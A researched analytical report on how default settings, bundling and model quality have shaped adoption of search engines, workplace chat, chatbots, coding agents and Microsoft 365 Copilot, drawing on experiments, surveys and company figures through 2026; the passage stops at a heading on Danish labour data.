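When asked to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of Google users switched, so the effort of changing a setting was not what kept them with Google. Most thought they preferred it. But of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it when the payments stopped. In a later survey, 66% of people who had kept Bing after a paid trial said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Of the 65 people who had started with Bing, 14% moved to Google when asked to choose. A paid trial of Google made no clear difference to this group, perhaps because they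 already knew what it was like.

Changing the default kept even more people on Bing. Among those who accepted the offer, Bing still had 46% of searches after two months, although the payment covered only two days. When the researchers asked why, 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues also tested the effect of search quality. For half of the people offered $10 for a two-week trial, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on every Bing page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points and people rated Bing lower, so they noticed. Yet Bing's later share fell by only 3.4 points, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero. The true effect could have been as large as 9 points, but even that is much smaller than the effect of changing the default for two days.

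The researchers then built a model of how people choose. In a simplified form, if Bing were the default in Chrome, its share there would be:

Bing's share = φ + (1 − φ) × S

Here φ is the share of people who never reconsider their default, an estimated 34%, and S is the share of everyone else who would choose Bing after trying it, about 18%. With Bing as the default, it would therefore get 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.18, or about 46%. With Google as the default, Bing loses everyone who never reconsiders and most of those who would choose it after trying it, because they have never tried it. That leaves Bing with only about 1%. The cost of switching barely matters in the model, at less than a cent per two weeks.

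The model also estimates the effects of possible remedies, counting only desktop users of Google and Bing. The last column shows the estimated change in consumer surplus, the dollar value users get from the service.

| Remedy | Google's share | Change in value per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
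| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Bing pays users $10 | 51.7% | +$107.36, mostly the payment itself |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Google would still have 75.8% of the search market if everyone paid attention, knew both products and could switch without effort. Most of its lead therefore reflects what people prefer, but Bing's share would more than double under those conditions, from 11% to 24%. Making Bing the default would add far more users, but many of them would like Google better, so user numbers alone would be a misleading measure of success.

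These numbers apply to desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were younger and more educated than US adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may respond unusually strongly to a $10 offer. The estimate for data sharing is the most speculative because it depends on how much extra data would improve Bing's results. Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

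### Microsoft Teams and Slack

Slack, a workplace chat service, had been on the market for three years when Microsoft released Teams in 2017 and included it in its office suites for businesses. By the companies' own counts, Teams had 13 million daily users in July 2019 and Slack had 12 million that October. After the pandemic closed offices, Teams reached 75 million in April 2020. Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft had tied Teams to Office, installed it for millions of people without asking and hidden its true cost.

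Price probably mattered more for workplace chat than it had for browsers, because Netscape could respond to a free rival by giving Navigator away, while Slack depended on subscription revenue. The buyer was also different. An employer's IT department usually picks one chat tool for everyone, so a bundle can win a whole company through one decision, and an employee who prefers another tool gains little from using it alone.

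It is unclear how much of Teams' growth came from the bundle. The pandemic suddenly increased demand for video meetings, which Teams offered along with chat, and Teams was closely integrated with the Office files that companies already used. Nobody ran an experiment like the one on Bing, and user counts alone are not enough to separate these causes.

The Commission's case concerned conduct since at least April 2019, according to Hausfeld's *No more Teams huddle?*. The Commission objected both to the distribution advantage and to limits on how well rival tools worked with Microsoft's products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission approved Microsoft's proposed commitments addressing competition concerns*. National Technology News's *EU accepts Microsoft commitments to resolve Teams competition case* reports that Microsoft changed its offer in 2023 and 2024, but the Commission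 called those changes insufficient.

In September 2025 the European Commission accepted a broader set of commitments and made them legally binding. Microsoft must sell its suites without Teams at a lower price and let customers with long-term licences switch to them, according to *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. It must also make rival tools work better with its products and let customers move their data out of Teams. The commitments last for up to ten years, and Microsoft avoided a possible fine, Newsday reported. The price difference shows customers what they pay for Teams, so rivals no longer have to justify their full price against a tool that appears to be free. But the change came more than six years after the conduct began, when many companies had already built their routines around Teams.

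### Predictions for AI assistants

Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office, and Google has put Gemini into Android, Chrome and Search. If these assistants follow the pattern of browsers, they should gain users slowly while people think they are clearly worse than standalone rivals, and much faster once the difference is hard to see. The effect of bundling should be largest among new users. Microsoft estimates that fewer than one in five working-age people used AI in early 2026, so most future users had probably not yet picked an assistant.

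The Bing experiment suggests that making an assistant the default could also win it lasting users, because some people would try it and find it better than they expected. But some of the added use would come from people whom another assistant would serve better, so usage figures for bundled assistants are likely to overstate how much they help.

Users can judge quality more easily with assistants than with search engines, at least on some tasks. Two assistants may seem equally good at answering a short factual question, much as Google and Bing do. Differences are easier to notice on longer work, where a program may fail to run or a bad draft may take an hour to fix. Noticing may not be enough to make people switch, since people in the experiment rated Bing lower when its results were in reverse order but were not clearly less likely to keep using it. An hour of repairs, though, is a much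 greater burden than a badly ordered page of links. Defaults should therefore matter most for quick, simple questions and least for demanding work that users can check. When users cannot check, as with a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar subject, a model's higher quality may do little to attract them.

Another difference, according to Chan and colleagues, is that people often use several assistants. They doubt that defaults are strong enough to lock users in, since anyone can reach a rival through a browser. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they cite a report that one in five AI users has more than one AI app, which means that four in five do not, and rival search engines were also easy to reach. Their argument about speed is stronger, because new models can change which assistant is best within months, while browsers improved through roughly annual releases.

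They also note that every use of an AI model requires computing power that its provider must pay for, whereas another copy of a browser cost almost nothing. This favours large companies that can fund a free assistant from other profits. It also gives those companies a reason to offer their largest audiences a cheaper, weaker model, which would leave standalone products with an advantage in quality.

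## How ChatGPT and coding agents grew without an incumbent platform

ChatGPT had no incumbent platform behind it when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. People had to find a website and open an account, while Microsoft, Google and Apple already controlled the operating systems, browsers and office software that most of them used every day. In early 2026 ChatGPT was still easily the most widely used chatbot in the United States, although a bundled rival of similar quality should eventually have overtaken it if AI assistants followed the pattern of browsers. Coding agents, programs that write, edit and test software with little supervision, have since grown quickly in a market where Microsoft had the best distribution channel.

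### ChatGPT's growth since 2022

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It had 100 million weekly users within a year and about 1.2 billion in early December 2026, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Growth between those dates was uneven. The table uses OpenAI's announcements, as reported by Willison (2025), Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI rounds its figures, so the monthly gains are approximate.

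| Period | Weekly users | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of March to August 2025 | 500 million to 700 million | 50 million |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 700 million to 900 million | 30 million |
| February to August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 20 million |
| August to late September 2026 | 1 billion to 1.2 billion | Over 100 million |
| Late September to early December 2026 | 1.2 billion, unchanged | None visible |

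OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). An agency report carried by CTV News links the delay to stronger competition. The jump in September may partly reflect a broader count, since OpenAI described the new figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

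Epoch AI compared ChatGPT's early growth with that of technologies US households adopted in the twentieth century. Electricity took about four decades to go from nothing to 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster, so Epoch AI extended the trend to 2022 and estimated that a typical new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% in just under two years and 30% in about two and a half.

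Much of that speed came from channels that other companies had already built. Households had to pay for a telephone and wait for a line, while most Americans in 2022 already had what they needed to open a free website. ChatGPT's advantage over other free apps is smaller. The News in Data calculates that ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. By the looser measure of monthly users, TikTok took 49 months, Instagram 92 and Facebook 103.

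Two bundled assistants reached a billion monthly users sooner than ChatGPT, by their owners' counts. Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, took 20 months, and Google's Gemini took about 41. But these counts can be too high. For May 2026, Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion.

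ChatGPT's popularity is weaker evidence for the importance of frontier capability than it appears, because most of its users did not have OpenAI's best models. Only about 5% paid for a subscription in April 2025, and Epoch AI notes that the free models usually fell far short of the state of the art. By December 2026 about 8% paid, though that count includes business plans, which earlier counts excluded. The launch also involved more than a better model. OpenAI had sold access to earlier models through a programming interface since 2020, but the general public began using its models only when OpenAI trained one for conversation, put it in a chat window and made it free.

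Most people also use ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify messages from consumer accounts and found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical guidance, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that use of ChatGPT's search feature had nearly tripled in a year, so looking up information has probably become more important since the study. Several assistants can now do these tasks about equally well, which gives a rival with a better distribution channel a chance to catch up.

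### The 2026 surveys and Gemini's gain

Pew Research Center surveyed US adults on 17–23 February 2026 about which chatbots they ever use and published the results in *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

| Age group | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44% | 24% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| 18–29 | 61% | 30% | 17% | 14% | 10% |
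| 30–49 | 55% | 34% | 22% | 17% | 9% |
| 50–64 | 37% | 20% | 19% | 13% | 4% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Copilot comes with Windows and Office, yet fewer than half as many people used it as used ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence for the importance of capability than it would normally be, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so model quality can't explain much of the difference. ChatGPT's early start, fame and product design probably matter more.

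Bundling may help chatbots reach older people. Adults under 30 were about three times as likely as those over 65 to use ChatGPT, but only 1.7 times as likely to use Copilot and 1.4 times as likely to use Meta AI. Older people may be less inclined to go looking for a chatbot but willing to try one that turns up in an app they know. Pew cautions that some differences in the table are not statistically significant, and "ever use" measures whether people use a chatbot at all, not how much.

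YouGov (2026) measures preference instead. It asks US adults who have used generative AI in the past 30 days which tools they would consider, and then which of those they like most. From February to July 2026, an average of 33.7% chose ChatGPT, 18.2% Gemini, 8.2% Copilot and 6.1% Claude. Between February and July, ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points and Gemini rose by 6.8, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini shrank by nearly 13 points. Copilot gained 3.0 points and Claude 0.8.

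Some of this shift could come from new users rather than from existing users changing their preference. Internet Explorer gained on Netscape partly because newcomers to the web mostly chose Explorer. But at least some existing AI users probably did change their preference, because there were probably too few new users to explain all of ChatGPT's decline. Its six-month average suggests that about 37% of users preferred it in February. If the number of AI users then grew by 10% and no newcomers preferred ChatGPT, its share would have fallen by only 3 to 4 points.

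It's harder to tell whether better models or Google's channels won users over to Gemini, because Google improved both at once. YouGov notes that Gemini's rise came as Google announced new models, agents and products around its annual developer conference. Copilot, the other assistant backed by a large software company's products, also gained, which suggests that placement mattered. But users also thought Gemini was good. Those who said it gave accurate information outnumbered those who said the opposite by 25 points, compared with 30 for ChatGPT and 14 for Copilot.

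Most likely, better models made Gemini an acceptable substitute for ChatGPT, and Google's search page, browser and phones then got more people to try it. Internet Explorer's share rose similarly once it was nearly as good as Netscape Navigator. A better test would compare people whose devices promote Gemini with people who have to seek it out. If Gemini gained equally in both groups, most of its growth would be due to better models.

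Claude's position shows how lacking a well-known channel can hold back a good product. Among people who had heard of it, its accuracy score was 24, close to Gemini's overall score. But only 59% of AI users had heard of it, compared with 94% for ChatGPT. Even so, the analytics firm Similarweb, cited by The News in Data, estimated that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later.

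### How coding agents grew

GitHub Copilot became generally available in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It suggested code inside the editors that programmers already used. Microsoft owned both Copilot and GitHub, where many programmers store and share their work, and made Visual Studio Code, one of the most popular editors. Copilot also had some good early results. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers with Copilot finished a small web-server task 55.8% faster, and three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which those using an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks.

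Rivals grew large anyway. Cursor is a separate code editor from the start-up Anysphere, which said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $1 billion. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025 as a program that developers install and run by typing commands. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion in June. In February 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put Claude Code's share of all commits (saved sets of changes to a program) on GitHub at about 4%.

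Models had become much better at programming before this growth. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark, tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs that users reported in open-source software. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that the best scores rose from 49% with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. They reached 72.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The review attributes most of the improvement to scaffolding, the software that lets a model search files, run tests and try again, because systems without it have levelled off near 20%. That probably understates the models' contribution, because a weak model gains little from a second attempt if it can't work out why the first one failed.

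The timing of this growth only loosely matches gains in capability. Claude Code's revenue grew more than fivefold in four months of 2026, when the benchmark score was rising slowly. One possible reason is that small gains in reliability matter a lot in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job without an error 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. Such an improvement could turn an agent that needs constant checking into one that a company will pay for. Companies also need time to approve and learn a new tool, so some of the growth in 2026 may be a delayed response to the better models of 2025.

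OpenAI's agent, Codex, is more informative because OpenAI had a huge audience from the start. The early figures come mainly from 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Main changes since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January | About 600,000 | Starting point |
| Late February | 1.6 million | GPT-5.3 Codex model and a desktop app |
| Early June | Over 5 million | GPT-5.5 model and the ability to operate other programs |
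| Mid-July | Over 9 million, including ChatGPT Work | GPT-5.6 model and a move into the ChatGPT desktop app |
| August | About 20 million, probably including ChatGPT Work | Continued growth inside ChatGPT |

Codex came out in April 2025, but it was still small at the end of that year even though ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. Developers generally thought Claude was better on large, complex projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's new model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on an overall index and beat it on a leading coding benchmark, and Codex began to grow quickly. Capability seems to have attracted users whom OpenAI's fame had not. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because OpenAI had given Codex little publicity and released the desktop app in the same month as the new model.

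The jump in July is weaker evidence about either factor. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and on the same day moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, a similar agent for office tasks. OpenAI then combined the two products' users in its announcements. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not defined an "active" user or said how many of these users were existing ChatGPT users who had tried a newly visible feature. OpenAI also suspended a limit on how much paying users could do in five hours, which made the agents more attractive regardless of their quality.

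Claude Code's growth slowed to 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew 20.8%. The August article from 虎嗅网 suggests that Anthropic had already won over the developers who were easiest to convince, while OpenAI could now reach a wider audience through ChatGPT. But Anthropic was still earning more at the end of July, with annualised revenue from all products of about $65 billion, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Sensor Tower had estimated in May that Claude had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's monthly users. Businesses that use AI heavily for demanding work can evidently bring in more money than a much larger audience asking short questions.

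### Effects on programmers' productivity

Rapid adoption doesn't prove that coding agents make programmers more productive. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of their tasks, whether they could use AI tools such as Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. These results describe early 2025 tools used by people who knew their software very well, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still a good reason not to accept users' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

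METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. Developers' reluctance also shows how strongly they had come to prefer these tools, though people can prefer a tool that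 saves effort even if it doesn't save much time.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both answers can be right if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nonessential dashboard. But the sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

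Epoch AI used records of finished work, which don't rely on memory. It examined 7,524 sets of changes to Codex's own public code and asked three AI models to estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the last quarter of 2025, 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of estimated work on 1.0% of their working days. That share rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2% in the second. The rise began in the same quarter as Codex's rapid growth, which is consistent with a real improvement in the tool. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

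Faster individual work can also create problems for the rest of a company. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the software analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than their output. The extra output may therefore overstate the benefit to the company, just as a faster machine in a factory achieves little if the next stage can't keep up.

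### Open channels and unusual users

Supporters of the distribution view can reply that all these products used existing channels. ChatGPT spread through web browsers and app stores. Anysphere built Cursor on the open-source code of Visual Studio Code, so programmers could switch without learning a new editor. Claude Code runs in the command-line window that developers already use. Large companies can buy Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, often under contracts they already have.

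Existing connections also help new models spread. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, moved to the latest version within two months. By comparison, Apple's iOS 18 took about five months to reach 70% of eligible iPhones. Developers can often switch models by changing a line of code, so improvements can reach users soon after release. The impact in such cases comes from both the better model and the channel that delivers it quickly.

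But the web, app stores and cloud services were also open to rivals. They help explain why AI products spread faster than electricity or the telephone, but not why people chose ChatGPT over Copilot or why developers paid for Claude Code. GitHub has offered Anthropic's models inside Copilot since late 2024, so Claude Code's appeal must come partly from how Anthropic designed the agent around the model. Microsoft owns GitHub but still saw some reason to use a competitor's agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code in early 2026 alongside GitHub's competing tool.

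A more serious objection is that programmers are unusual. They are comfortable installing new software and connecting an agent to their other tools. They can also run the code an agent writes to see whether it works, so they notice when one model is better than another. Most office workers can't test a report or a sales plan so easily, and many can't install software without permission. A better agent for lawyers or accountants therefore might not spread as quickly as Claude Code did. By June 2026 about 20% of Codex's users were not developers, which suggests some demand outside programming. But many of them arrived after OpenAI had made Codex easier to use and added features for office work, so their adoption doesn't show that capability alone was enough.

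### AI companies' own channels

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to rely less on other companies' platforms. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, to develop its own devices. These could eventually give OpenAI a channel that Apple and Google do not control. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a set of programming tools that Claude Code runs on. The purchase mainly gives Anthropic more control over Claude Code, which developers already seek out. Anthropic has also expanded from Claude Code into Cowork, an agent for other kinds of office work.

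ChatGPT has itself become a distribution channel, so OpenAI can now put new products in front of its existing users, as Microsoft could with Windows. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI launched more than 20 products, including a potential competitor to Google's office suite and agents called dots (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Dots can take on continuing tasks, such as watching for a price drop and requesting a refund. In December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they were available to ordinary subscribers worldwide and enabled by default for large organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise.

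Advertising to this audience also helps pay for free access. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, advertising in ChatGPT reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after it began. This revenue makes it easier for OpenAI to compete with Google and Meta, which can fund free assistants from their existing advertising businesses. But users of a popular product do not necessarily adopt its owner's other products. OpenAI launched a web browser, Atlas, in October 2025, when ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, and began phasing it out the following July.

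## AI in office suites and its effect on work

Microsoft started with the distribution channel that OpenAI lacked in 2022. Organisations pay for more than 450 million seats in Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and many of their employees have it open all day. In 2023 Microsoft added an AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draft documents, summarise meetings and answer questions from a company's own files. By July 2026 employers had bought Copilot for about 7% of those seats.

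### Price, bundles and paid seats

Microsoft gave away Internet Explorer and Teams, but it launched Copilot as an add-on at $30 per user per month, according to Windows Central, so employers had to justify the extra spending. Copilot's slow start is therefore weak evidence against the power of bundling.

Microsoft (2026) first disclosed the number of paid seats in January. The rest of the table comes from its April and July investor calls and its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

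| Date in 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million seats | Microsoft's statement about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 15 million | 3.3% | Daily users up tenfold in a year |
| 29 April | Over 20 million | 4.4% | Queries per user up nearly 20% in a quarter |
| 29 July | Over 30 million | About 7% | Conversations per user nearly doubled in a year |
| 28 October | No new total | Unknown | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter and over fivefold in a year |

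The count leaves out consumer subscriptions and Copilot Chat users, whose more limited assistant comes with business subscriptions at no extra charge (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). In January, Microsoft said Chat had "multiples more" than 15 million users, without giving a figure.

Microsoft added about 5 million paid Copilot seats between its January and April earnings calls and about 10 million between April and July. The distribution channel had barely changed since 2023, so a better product may explain the acceleration. Microsoft reported in July that user satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters and that Copilot had become 25% faster in the latest quarter. Agent Mode, which lets Copilot carry out several steps of work inside a document, had also become the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in April.

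But Copilot also became cheaper for many buyers. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that many customers were getting 20 to 40% off the list price. In May Microsoft began selling E7, a $99 bundle that combines Copilot with its most expensive office plan and tools for managing AI agents. Millions of the new seats came through E7, so it's hard to tell how much of the growth came from Copilot's quality. The bundle also makes seat counts a poorer measure of demand. The accounting firm EY gave E7 to 400,000 employees, some of whom probably didn't particularly want an AI assistant.

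### Why measures of Copilot use disagree

Microsoft's fivefold growth in daily users seems at first to conflict with data from DeskTime, a company whose software records how employees spend their time on computers. DeskTime (2026) analysed more than 50,000 users and found that Copilot accounted for only 0.88% of their time in AI tools between January and April 2026, down from 1.00% in 2025. ChatGPT accounted for 74.71%, Gemini for 14.38% and Claude for 8.56%.

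The figures differ partly because Microsoft reported growth, while DeskTime reported a share of the time spent in AI tools. DeskTime found that this total time was on course to triple in 2026. If it did, use of a product whose share fell from 1.00% to 0.88% would still have grown about 2.6-fold. Microsoft's comparison also runs to September, five months after DeskTime's data end, and employers bought more than 10 million seats in between.

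The two companies also measure different things. Someone who asks Copilot one question a day is a daily user, but adds only a minute or so to the time spent in AI tools. If they ask it inside Outlook, tracking software may well count that minute as Outlook use. Rize's *Which AI Tools Do People Actually Use?*, based on a similar tracker, labels its category "Copilot (web)", which suggests it leaves out use inside Office programs. TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate?* (2026) adds that DeskTime's customers may not be typical of office workers. Copilot's true share of AI time is therefore probably above 1%, but it would have to be many times higher to come near ChatGPT's.

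Other evidence also points to light use in the first half of 2026. Digital Trends reported that only 20 to 30% of people with a paid licence used Copilot in a given week, which would have been 4 to 6 million people at the time. The origin of that range is uncertain, because Digital Trends attributes it to surveys of companies, while IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributes it to a leaked memo by Copilot's head, Jacob Andreou. According to IDM, Andreou told staff in the memo that Copilot must "earn the right to exist". The separate Copilot app had about 6 million daily users in February 2026, against 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Gemini, according to Sensor Tower estimates cited in UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*.

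Microsoft says weekly engagement with Copilot is "on par with Outlook and Teams." It did not define engagement, but the claim probably describes how often the average Copilot user opens the product rather than how many people use it. If so, it does not contradict the evidence above.

In a survey of US adults, Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that Copilot was the most common paid AI service, both for people who used AI mainly for work and for those who used it mainly for personal tasks. Epoch AI thinks this is likely because Copilot is bundled with Microsoft 365. Many people have a Copilot licence from their employer but still open ChatGPT, so Copilot can lead in access even though ChatGPT is used much more intensively.

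### Gemini in Workspace and the Australian case

In January 2025, Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as an add-on to Workspace, its office suite, and included it in business subscriptions for a modest price increase. Gemini's share of the time DeskTime tracked in AI tools rose from 4.80% in 2024 to 14.38% in early 2026. Removing the separate purchase may have contributed to this rise, but Gemini's models also improved over the period, and people can use Gemini through Android, Chrome and Google's website without Workspace.

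In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family consumer plans in Australia and raised their annual prices by 45% and 29%. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued a year later, alleging that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept the new price or cancel, when they could have kept their old plan without Copilot at the old price. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to those who switched back. The complaint concerned what customers were told, whereas the European case over Teams was about harm to competitors. Consumer subscriptions may therefore overstate demand for AI, since customers who don't notice the cheaper plan pay for Copilot by default.

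### Trials of Copilot

The best evidence on how Copilot changes work comes from an experiment Microsoft ran with its customers during the early rollout. Dillon and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months. A lottery determined which workers got Copilot, so differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect who was keenest to try it. The researchers measured behaviour from activity records in Outlook, Teams and Word rather than asking people how much time they had saved.

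| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of offering Copilot | Estimated effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in Outlook | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Time in Outlook outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Working time in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
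| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |

The third column is the more reliable one, because it compares everyone who won the lottery with everyone who lost. The researchers then estimated the effect on regular users, meaning people who used Copilot more than half the time. In simplified form:

Effect on regular users = effect of offering Copilot ÷ increase in the share of regular users

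The email figures imply that the offer turned about 36% of people into regular users (1.3 / 0.36 = 3.6). The method assumes that occasional users save nothing. If they save a little, the calculation overstates the effect on regular users by including those savings. Among everyone who used Copilot at all, about 80% of those offered it, the saving was two hours of email a week in the second half of the experiment.

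Workers with Copilot handled about the same amount of email in less time, but they didn't finish more documents or spend less time in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could change alone. They could handle email differently on their own, but shortening a meeting takes agreement from the other people in it, few of whom had Copilot. The researchers found no significant difference in these changes among workers with more licensed colleagues. But even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, so this was a weak test of what happens when a whole team gets the tool.

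The firms differed in how they trained people to use Copilot and how much they encouraged its use, and its effects differed too. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, found as many firms where Copilot significantly increased time in meetings as firms where it reduced that time. People with an assistant that summarises meetings well may skip some meetings, or they may do more of their work in meetings.

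The UK government's trials were large but relied more on what staff reported. About 20,000 civil servants used Copilot in the last three months of 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000-licence pilot from the same period and found that people saved time on some writing tasks, but it found no robust evidence that this had raised productivity. In July 2026, Microsoft told investors that NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which it saved users an average of 43 minutes a day. Microsoft did not explain how the trial measured this. The saving comes to 3.6 hours over a five-day week, as much as Dillon and colleagues estimated for regular users alone.

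Even the smallest of these savings seems to justify Copilot's price of $30 a month, which would buy 45 minutes of work from an employee who costs $40 an hour. An average saving of 1.3 hours a week adds up to more than seven times that over a month. Yet by the end of 2025 employers had bought Copilot for only one seat in thirty. They may have doubted the savings or worried about security. Many probably also doubted that saving an hour a week, a few minutes at a time, would increase their sales or reduce their expenses.

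### AI use across the workforce

Surveys that cover every AI tool show wide but mostly occasional use. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 50% used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% every day, so only about a quarter of those who used AI at work used it daily. By August, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

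Employers' adoption of AI is catching up with their employees' use of it. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the share of employees who said their employer had adopted AI rose from 41% in February to 47% in the second quarter, a much faster rise than in individual use. Gallup also found that employees whose managers actively support AI were nearly twice as likely to use it often. This is only a correlation, and managers may be more supportive in jobs where AI is more useful.

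Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,021 US adults in March 2026. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week and used it at least as much for work as for anything else, 27% said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks and 21% said they had begun doing new tasks because of it. Of employed AI users, 76% of those with a subscription from their employer used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own and 38% of those on free versions. Employer-provided subscriptions may increase work use, but employees who are keen to use AI also ask for them.

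### Earnings, hours and jobs in Denmark

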